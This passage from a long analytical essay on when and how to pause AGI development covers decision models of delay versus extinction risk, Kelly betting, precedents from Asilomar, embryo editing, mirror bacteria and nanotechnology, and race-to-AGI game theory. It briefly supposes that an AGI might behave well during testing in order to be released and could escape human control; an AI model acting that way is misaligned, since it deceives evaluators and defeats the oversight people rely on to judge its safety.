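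He does not recommend any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could make matters worse. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If chips kept improving during a ban, AI could advance explosively once the ban ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, as each new set of officials found a reason to put off the launch.

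### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future, left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He suspects Bostrom wants to argue for speed while remaining free to say he was only exploring one point of view. In a preface to the paper's online forum version, Bostrom says he had planned to cover the reduction of existential risk too, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply to critics defends studying the interests of existing people as one part of a fuller ethical view.

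This is a reasonable way to study a complicated question, but readers can easily mistake one part for the whole. Jack Clark (2026) introduced the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Haggstrom had worried that the paper would encourage people who run such companies.

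Haggstrom also argues that the model ignores what existing people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, or even a 1% chance, in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it seems likely. Many people care about their grandchildren's grandchildren, or about humanity carrying on, and a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves this out. Bostrom considers love for living relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people would delay for their grandchildren and young people would hurry for their grandparents.

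Another problem is that the model treats a risk to everyone as equivalent to the certain death of some. Bostrom notes that we could read the chance of extinction as the expected fraction of people the launch kills. Killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree to that. Someone who refuses needs a reason to accept a 97% chance of killing everyone, since each person's chance of dying is the same.

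One reason might be that everyone faces the lottery on equal terms, but people can reasonably object to a lottery they did not agree to enter, whereas a patient who chooses risky surgery has consented to the risk. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper.

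### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have weighed delay against risk in terms of money as well as years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year of use but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up these figures to show how the trade-off works.

Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so they should keep using the AI. As they get richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If the risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% from the start, and they should never use the AI.

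How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, welfare has a ceiling, and each doubling closes half the remaining gap to it. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

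The ceiling on welfare limits what even infinite wealth could be worth. With Jones's figures, an American today has a welfare of 6, where the ceiling is 7, and should accept at most a one in seven chance of death to reach it. In a second model, where AI carries a single risk at the start, the limit is about half that, 7.1%, because people would get richer even without AI.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. At a coefficient of 2, an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If it also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. In this model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra goods do, so people can weigh them directly against the chance of dying.

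Jones finds that caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if the AI brings only wealth. If it also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using the AI with never using it. If people could wait until the AI was safer, nearly all those later generations would still get their longer lives, and the case for taking a 90% risk would disappear. Jones acknowledges that delaying may be best while safety work is still reducing the risk.

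Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the program had failed to find the best answer in some cases, and that a pause was worthwhile in those cases when the model was run with new code. A programming mistake can therefore make a worthwhile pause look unjustified, even if the model's assumptions are sensible.

### Repeated bets

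The calculations so far treat AGI as a single gamble, but people may face several. Taleb and colleagues pointed out that small risks of ruin accumulate. If people develop fifty technologies, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, their chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%.

Alexander's "Kelly Bets on Civilization", a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a rule from gambling to explain why a favourable bet can still be too large. A gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet on a coin flip once a day at double or nothing. She is slightly psychic, so she guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average, so she maximises her average winnings by betting everything every day. After five days of this, she would have about $7,600 on average but a 76% chance of having nothing. The average is high only because she would have $32,000 if she won every time.

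The Kelly rule gives the fraction of her money to bet each time to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet, this fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.75 − 0.25, or half her money. If she bets half each time and wins 15 of her first 20 bets, she will have about $13,700. If she bets everything each time, she has a 0.3% chance of having any money left after 20 bets.

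Alexander thinks most technologies are good bets with moderate stakes. Leaded petrol and thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that harmed unborn children, turned out badly, but society mostly recovered and went on to invent better things. Building a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people tried ten technologies like AI, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, they would have a one in 1,024 chance of surviving. The example is dramatic because the assumed risk is 50%; at 1% each, they would have about a 90% chance.

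People sometimes object that the rule is for gamblers who will bet again, whereas humanity builds its first AGI only once. A commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* suggests that a large bet may be fine once, but that someone who bets repeatedly has to keep some money for the next round. The objection is strongest if a successful AGI would protect people from later dangers, because humanity might then not face a long series of gambles.

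However, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that repetition never justified the Kelly rule. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should bet everything each time, even in a long series. People who find this crazy must already think that the second $1,000 is worth less to them than the first, and this is just as true when they bet once. So staking everything does not become sensible just because the decision is made only once. But supporters of caution have to say how bad the loss would be and can't simply appeal to the rule.

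Taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because it never allows anyone to bet everything without being certain of winning. Like Martin Peterson's rule, it gives no guidance if every option carries some chance of extinction. Alexander does not apply it that strictly. He accepts that every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world, and he would find it depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI.

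Some readers of Astral Codex Ten used the rule to argue against him. One argued that refusing to develop a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet, since only someone certain of disaster should give up every benefit. But refusing for now doesn't stake everything, provided that people can change their minds later. Another reader pointed out that AI research consists of many projects, so people can try a few, see how they turn out and then do more. That describes chess programs and chatbots well, but it fits less well once a system could escape human control, because people can't limit the risk to part of humanity.

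### Preserving people until AGI is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people must choose between gambling now and never having AGI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say that delay would lead to deaths unless superintelligence would have killed the same people anyway. They would speed up medical research instead, using AI specialised for it. For people who would still die too soon, they suggest preserving the brain after death until medicine can revive them. They argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost certainly repair a well-preserved brain.

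Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, so the chance of success is a guess. Imagine a woman with a year to live who puts it at 5%. If she gives AGI built today a 1% chance of going well, brain preservation is the better choice for her, and it doesn't endanger anyone else. If she gives AGI an 80% chance, preservation is a poor substitute. The suggestion is therefore much more persuasive to someone who already shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism.

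Preservation would also make little difference to the earlier calculation unless it worked well and most people used it. If everyone who died during a one-year wait had a 50% chance of revival, a 20% risk would have to fall only to about 19.7% in that year, instead of 19.4%. With a 5% chance of revival, the difference would be barely noticeable.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure. Many might refuse. Anyone who argues for haste on these patients' behalf ought to offer some evidence of what the patients want.

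### The inputs in dispute

People who disagree about waiting could use the same formula and still reach different answers, because they would put different things into it:

- The chance that an AGI built now would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is close to certain, Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and Goertzel thinks there is no rational way to estimate it.
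- How much safer a year of waiting would make it. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have an AGI to study, while Yudkowsky wants them to understand how to make one safe before they build it.
- What success would bring. An AGI that makes people richer justifies much less risk than one that lets them live for centuries, and medical research might provide some of those years without it.
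- Who counts. Including future generations makes even a small reduction in risk worth a long delay.
- What else could happen during the wait, including an engineered plague, or a temporary ban that nobody ever lifts.

The first two make a large difference even if only people now alive count. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares accepted everything else in Bostrom's basic model, including the high death rate, but put the present risk at 99%. Under his formula, they should wait about 16 years if research reduced the risk by 10% a year, and about 35 years if it reduced the risk by 1% a year. If research didn't reduce the risk at all, they should never launch.

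## What earlier precautions achieved in genetics and nanotechnology

Biologists have more than once stopped promising work because they thought it might be dangerous, so there is some evidence about what a pause can achieve. Nanotechnologists also wrote safety rules, but nobody has built the machines those rules cover.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, the fear was that a bacterium biologists handled every day might become able to transmit cancer.

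In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried them most. Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had led the development of the technique. The group could not force anyone to comply, but most scientists accepted the halt. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, explains that the group also urged scientists from around the world to meet and discuss the hazards.

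About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four participants who were not scientists recalled that they were there to warn the others how severely society would punish them if a "Frankenstein bug" got out and hurt people. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg noticed that scientists admitted the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. This is a good reason not to let developers be the only judges of their own work.

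The participants agreed to resume most of the research and to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the lab. The two kinds reinforce each other. Suppose a flask holds a billion bacteria, one in 10,000 escapes from the room, and one in 100 million of those can survive outside. About 100,000 bacteria escape, but the chance that any survive is about one in 1,000.

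In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. Companies did not have to follow them, but many submitted their plans for review.

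The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Biologists had learned more about how poorly laboratory strains survive in the gut. They had also tested one fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Goertzel proposes much the same method for AGI, but an AGI, unlike bacteria, might behave well during testing in order to be released.

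### Whether the pause prevented anything

People often cite Asilomar as a case in which scientists foresaw a danger and acted in time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Katja Grace's investigation of whether this is true. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* says that people generally regarded the meeting and its guidelines as a success. Most of the halted work resumed after only seven months. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay probably caused few deaths.

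On a less favorable reading, the scientists guarded against a danger that hardly existed, and the rules hindered useful work. In 1977, a San Francisco team working on the insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it, and had to destroy the results and start again. In 1978, a Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in Britain because the rules for human genes were so strict, but rat DNA contaminated its samples and it came back with the rat insulin gene instead. Genentech, a new company, produced human insulin first, using a gene it had made from chemicals, which the strictest rules did not cover.

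Both readings can be right. The biologists of 1974 did not know that the danger was small, and a seven-month halt let them start finding out with little delay to their research. But if the danger was small, there would have been no disaster even without the halt. Asilomar is therefore almost no evidence that a pause can prevent a catastrophe, though it is good evidence that scientists can pause their work and later resume it.

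Critics also complain that the scientists set themselves a narrow agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and invited very few outsiders. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, evidently not convinced that Asilomar had settled the matter, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

The organisers had a reasonable defence for their narrow agenda, since a conference that also tried to settle the ethics of redesigning people might not have agreed on anything, including laboratory safety. But they could have held a second, wider discussion alongside the first. The agenda also left out what may have been the greatest danger, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was then expanding and which laboratory safety rules would not have stopped.

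*Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account of a 2025 meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, also points out that the Asilomar approach equated containment with safety. That makes little sense for a modified crop, which has to be planted outdoors to be useful, and it doesn't help much with an AI system that a company intends to sell to millions of people.

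### Edited embryos

David Baltimore, another of Asilomar's organisers, chaired an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. By then, the editing tool CRISPR had made it fairly easy to change a chosen gene in an embryo, and the child would pass the change on. In their statement, the summit's organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with such an embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The statement had no legal force, and the organisers did not specify who would decide whether society agreed.

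In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edits were meant to disable a gene that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The girls did not need this protection at birth, because clinics could already reliably keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third edited child was born in 2019.

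Other scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It found that his team had forged ethical approval documents. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had advised him against it, but none spoke out publicly. The punishment may have deterred others, but the three children had already been born.

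In March 2019, Berg, Eric Lander and 16 others called for a global moratorium in *Nature*. They wanted governments to forbid pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it announced its intention, discussed it with other countries and judged that its people broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue, and so could treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited. Governments never collectively adopted the plan.

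Many countries had their own bans, however. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and three colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, though five of the 75 allowed possible exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted them. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. In the United States, a clause in federal spending laws has stopped regulators from considering applications for trials since December 2015. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so a single budget negotiation could end the restriction.

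Companies began to test these limits in 2025. In May, three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. By the end of the year, several American start-ups were openly working towards edited embryos. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it would not proceed to a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A moratorium may be much harder to keep now that investors expect a product than it was to support when nobody had one to sell.

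### A risk to a child or to the species

These rules mainly protect children. An editing tool can cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and the child has to live with the result. Disabling the gene that He Jiankui chose may also make some infections, including West Nile virus, more dangerous.

None of this threatens humanity. Suppose an edited woman carries a change in one of her two copies of a gene, and she and her descendants have two children each. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the change, so each generation will have one carrier on average, or probably fewer if the change is harmful. A self-copying machine would keep doubling, but a change like this might still have only one carrier after 300 years, in a world where about 130 million babies are born every year.

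The risk would be larger if clinics gave the same edit to hundreds of millions of people and it left them all vulnerable to one disease. That would take decades, during which doctors could notice the problem and stop. So embryo editing is a good test of whether scientists obey a rule when someone wants to be first, but not of how to prevent extinction.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror-image bacteria, which Nielsen discusses as a case of scientists stopping themselves, come much closer to an existential risk. Thirty-eight scientists published a warning about them in *Science* in December 2024, and a technical report of about 300 pages set out the evidence. One of the scientists, the University of Minnesota biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group thought that nobody could build mirror bacteria for at least ten years and recommended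 that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Scientists discussed the warning at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. They disagreed mostly about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. But some of the tools for making larger ones would also make it easier to create a mirror cell. Banning only the last step might still let researchers get within one step of creating one, but useful drugs would be lost if every earlier step were banned.

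With mirror-image organisms, biologists did as Joy had urged and decided early what not to build. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. As a result, they cannot settle how dangerous the organism is as biologists did in the 1970s, by making it and testing it on mice. They can study separate parts of the question, such as how immune systems react to individual mirror-image molecules, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may never be able to prove it decisively.

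It is too early to call the warning a success, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now even without it. A better test will come if the work becomes cheap enough for a single small laboratory to do.

### Drexler's assemblers and Freitas's limits

Drexler warned about nanotechnology even further in advance. In 1986, he wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". He feared that some of these self-copying devices might outcompete living things. In his example, tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days.

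Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast this could happen. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that the simplest machine of this kind would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. One such machine would need about 109 doublings to use up the carbon in all living things, which could in theory take about three hours.

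Several things would slow it down. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to spread around the world. They might also have to wait for scarce elements. The designs Freitas looked at contain far more sulphur than living things do, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. But releasing machines in many places could avoid the first delay, and a better design might avoid the second.

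The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumes that turning living matter into machines releases about 100 million joules per kilogram, and that the world has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that adds roughly 5% to the heat the Earth's surface gets from the sun. In his simple model, temperature rises with the fourth root of heat, so 5% more heat raises the Earth's absolute temperature by a little over 1%, or about 4°C, which he thinks people would notice. Converting everything in 12 days would raise the average temperature to the boiling point of water.

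Freitas concludes that machines slow enough to go unnoticed would leave plenty of time to respond, and that faster ones would be noticed. He also thinks they are very unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would be extremely hard to design. Drexler had thought a simple laboratory accident might produce them.

The calculation makes the three-hour disaster look much less plausible, but it depends on the figure of 100 million joules. Freitas reports Drexler's view that very efficient machines might release a thousandth as much heat, and so could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Nobody knows how to design machines that efficient. In another of Freitas's scenarios, floating machines powered by sunlight would go from dimming the sun by 1% to blotting it out in three and a half hours. He thinks sensitive dust monitors could detect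 them much earlier. The monitors would help only if they were already installed and a defence was ready, and the defences he describes are fleets of nanomachines that do not exist.

Freitas still called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision, and for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots. The moratorium would have allowed other nanotechnology and computer simulations of such machines. This is consistent with *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, where he and Ralph Merkle, inventor of the broadcast architecture, later opposed relinquishing the whole field for much the same reasons as Kurzweil.

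### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation brought Drexler, Merkle and ten others to Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to write safety rules for molecular nanotechnology. They wanted to copy the success of the NIH guidelines. The central rule in the version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 is the one Kurzweil cited, against artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Several design rules support it:

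- The machines should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that any that escape run out of it.
- They should need broadcast instructions in order to copy themselves, as in Merkle's design.
- A machine that does carry its own blueprint should keep it encrypted, so that a single copying mistake turns the whole blueprint into nonsense.
- Designers should build in a date on which the machines stop working.
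- Replicating systems should keep a record of what they have made, so that inspectors can trace the copies.

The encryption rule is meant to keep the machines from evolving. When a bacterium makes a small mistake in copying its DNA, its offspring usually still works and occasionally works better, which is how bacteria become resistant to drugs. If any mistake ruins a machine's whole blueprint, a faulty copy cannot build anything, so natural selection has no slightly different machines to work on.

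The artificial vitamin resembles a precaution from the 1970s. The first weakened *E. coli* strain that the NIH approved needed nutrients it could hardly find outside a laboratory. Biologists could grow the strain, release it into test animals and count the bacteria that survived. The nanotechnologists had no replicators to test. Their rules look sensible, but nobody knows whether engineers could follow them or whether the rules would work.

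The rules were also voluntary. A later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), turned them into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5. A careless laboratory could give itself a 5, though a careful one might learn something from the exercise. The draft expresses the hope that later versions will lead to inspections, insurance requirements and penalties. It does not endorse a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

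That objection is strong if one violator could do enormous damage and nobody else had a defence. But it applies to any rule, including the Foresight rules, which a malicious engineer would ignore. The drafters accepted this and wanted researchers to develop defences against deliberate abuse.

### Whether the machines could work

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the rules addressed an impossible danger. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange of letters in which his public argument with Drexler ended.

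Smalley had imagined an assembler picking up single atoms with tiny fingers. The fingers would have to be made of atoms too, so there would be no room for enough of them to control a reaction (he called this the "fat fingers" problem). An atom might also stick to a finger and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would push whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules inside living cells, also work without fingers.

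Smalley replied that if the assembler used something like an enzyme, it would need water, and so could not make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler said he meant mechanical factories with conveyors and computers, and no enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley compared this mechanical approach to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that if a robot arm pushed two molecules together, they would react, but usually in the wrong way.

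Smalley's claim about water was too strong, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had not found one scientist willing to endorse it. According to The New Atlantis (2004), no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's proposal. But that does not show that the machines he proposed are possible. Smalley's better point was that Drexler had not shown that enough reactions would work reliably, which only experiments could settle.

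Drexler asked for an independent review, and the US National Research Council published one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to do. In 2023, the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* was still comparing at least six possible approaches, including an artificial ribosome and assembly with a microscope tip.

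The warnings about self-copying machines did harm even though the machines did not exist. Smalley feared that frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the campaign group ETC took up the subject after Joy's essay and called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, most of which had nothing to do with self-copying machines. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complains that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade because people had misread his warning. Scientists who see this happen to a colleague may keep their own worries to themselves.

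### Factories in place of free-living machines

By then, Drexler had decided that the dangerous machines were unnecessary. He and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) that a desktop factory could build things molecule by molecule even if none of its parts could function in the wild. Its machines would be fixed in place and would rely on the factory for power, prepared chemicals and instructions. Jacobstein writes that a machine removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

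Production could still grow very quickly. If a factory could make all the parts for another in a day, and people assembled and supplied each new one, one factory would become 1,024 in ten days. The number doubles as before, but growth stops when people stop delivering the chemicals. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a free-living replicator, and a manufacturer would lose nothing by agreeing to that ban.

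In the Times Higher Education article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and Phoenix worried more about people using the factories to make ordinary weapons in huge numbers, which would be easier than making goo and much more attractive to armies. So the safer design would make an accident far less likely but would do little about an arms race, which Bostrom ranked in 2002 as the greater danger.

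### What carries over to AGI

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looks for cases in which scientists or companies restrained themselves without much help from governments. It finds only six that seem somewhat similar to AI, including Asilomar. Restraint seems more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, governments look ready to step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. The cases in genetics and nanotechnology differ a good deal on these points, and AGI differs from all of them:

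| | Who has to comply | Cost of complying | Detecting a violation | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small group of laboratories | Months of delay | Fairly easy, since scientists wanted to publish | Very little |
| Edited embryos | Any skilled laboratory with a willing clinic | Low for most scientists, high for the start-ups | Hard before a birth | Low until 2025, now growing |
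| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Low if drug research can continue | Fairly easy while the work is slow and expensive | Little |
| Free-living nanomachines | Nobody yet | Almost none if factories work without them | Unknown | None |
| AGI | A few leading companies, perhaps many more later | Very high | Easier for huge data centres than for copied systems | Enormous |

AI shares some of the features that helped in 1974. Only a few companies can train the most capable systems, and some of the field's most respected scientists have warned about the danger. Biologists who ignored the NIH's guidelines risked losing their grants, and governments could similarly cut off the supply of specialised chips to an AI company that ignored the terms of its licence.

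Even in a small field, a voluntary precaution can fail if one member refuses to follow it. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a French team published anyway. He Jiankui needed only a small team and some willing couples to edit human embryos. AGI is harder to control than embryo editing in one respect, because people can copy a finished system.

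The most important difference is probably commercial pressure. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use. Berg and his colleagues could stop without laying off staff, disappointing investors or losing customers to a rival. The rules already existed by the time insulin became very valuable, though one team still broke them. AI companies have also tried pauses, but they already had billions of dollars in revenue to protect.

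Biologists could also relax their rules safely because they learned when the rules were too strict by estimating a risk, containing it, measuring it and revising the estimate. Developers can do the same with weak AI systems, but the results become less reliable if a system can recognise that it is being tested.

Phoenix and Drexler's approach would be the most attractive to copy because it removes the dangerous property and keeps the product, as Aguirre's Tool AI would. No customer wants a nanomachine that can survive in the wild, so that ability is easy to give up. Autonomy in AI will be much harder to give up because many customers are paying for systems that can work without supervision.

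## Whether AI developers' precautions hold under competition

When people ask AI companies to stop, the companies usually reply that if one stopped alone, somebody less careful would take the lead. Shane Legg made a version of this point to Yudkowsky in 2008. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

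The argument may be right about a particular pair of developers, but it can't be right about all of them, since they can't all be more careful than their rivals. People also sometimes use it to justify too much. A company with good reason not to stop alone could still keep its precautions while it continues, or promise to stop if the others do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

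A team values building a safe AI first at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival building a safe AI first at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which of them builds the safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when:

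s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise they settle at the level it gives, because no team could do better by changing its level alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

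More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. This result counts against asking AI companies to publish their progress, although secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

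The model accounts for how bad a disaster would be only through *e*, the harm from losing divided by the harm from a disaster, so a disaster twice as bad halves *e*. Teams that feared a disaster much more than losing would be careful without any agreement.

### Two firms that choose between care and speed

An invented example helps show when that happens. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if only one is fast and 30% if both are fast. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and each firm loses 1 if there is.

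If both firms are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.425. The same method gives the other results, including those for a disaster that costs each firm 2:

| Cost of disaster | A firm's own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care | 0.425 | −0.04 |
| 1 | Speed | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Care | 0.375 | −0.24 |
| 2 | Speed | 0.24 | −0.25 |

When the loss from a disaster is 1, each firm does better by choosing speed over care, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose speed and get 0.05 each, although they would have got 0.425 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Raising the loss to 2 makes care the better choice, whatever the rival does.

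When a disaster costs between about 1.1 and 1.9, each firm does best by copying the other. At 1.5, for example, a firm with a careful rival gets 0.4 from care and 0.34 from speed, while a firm with a fast rival gets −0.14 from care and −0.10 from speed. The two firms will be careful if they trust each other and will race if they don't, so letting each check what the other is doing may be enough to keep both careful. When a disaster costs only 1, checking is not enough, because a firm still gains by cheating. A fine of 0.1, a tenth of the prize, would make care the better choice if it were certain to be imposed.

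Some researchers doubt that fear of disaster can restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe they would share. In the two-firm example, the size of the catastrophe does matter, because each firm's haste adds to the danger. If a firm believed that its rival would cause the disaster anyway, it would expect the same harm whether or not it joined the race, so that harm would not affect its decision. A developer who thinks AGI is both dangerous and inevitable therefore has less reason to be careful than one who thinks it can be prevented.

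*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. In the example, if a firm's haste would provoke its rival to rush too, the firm should value haste at 0.05 rather than 0.44. Care is worth 0.425, so the firm should choose care.

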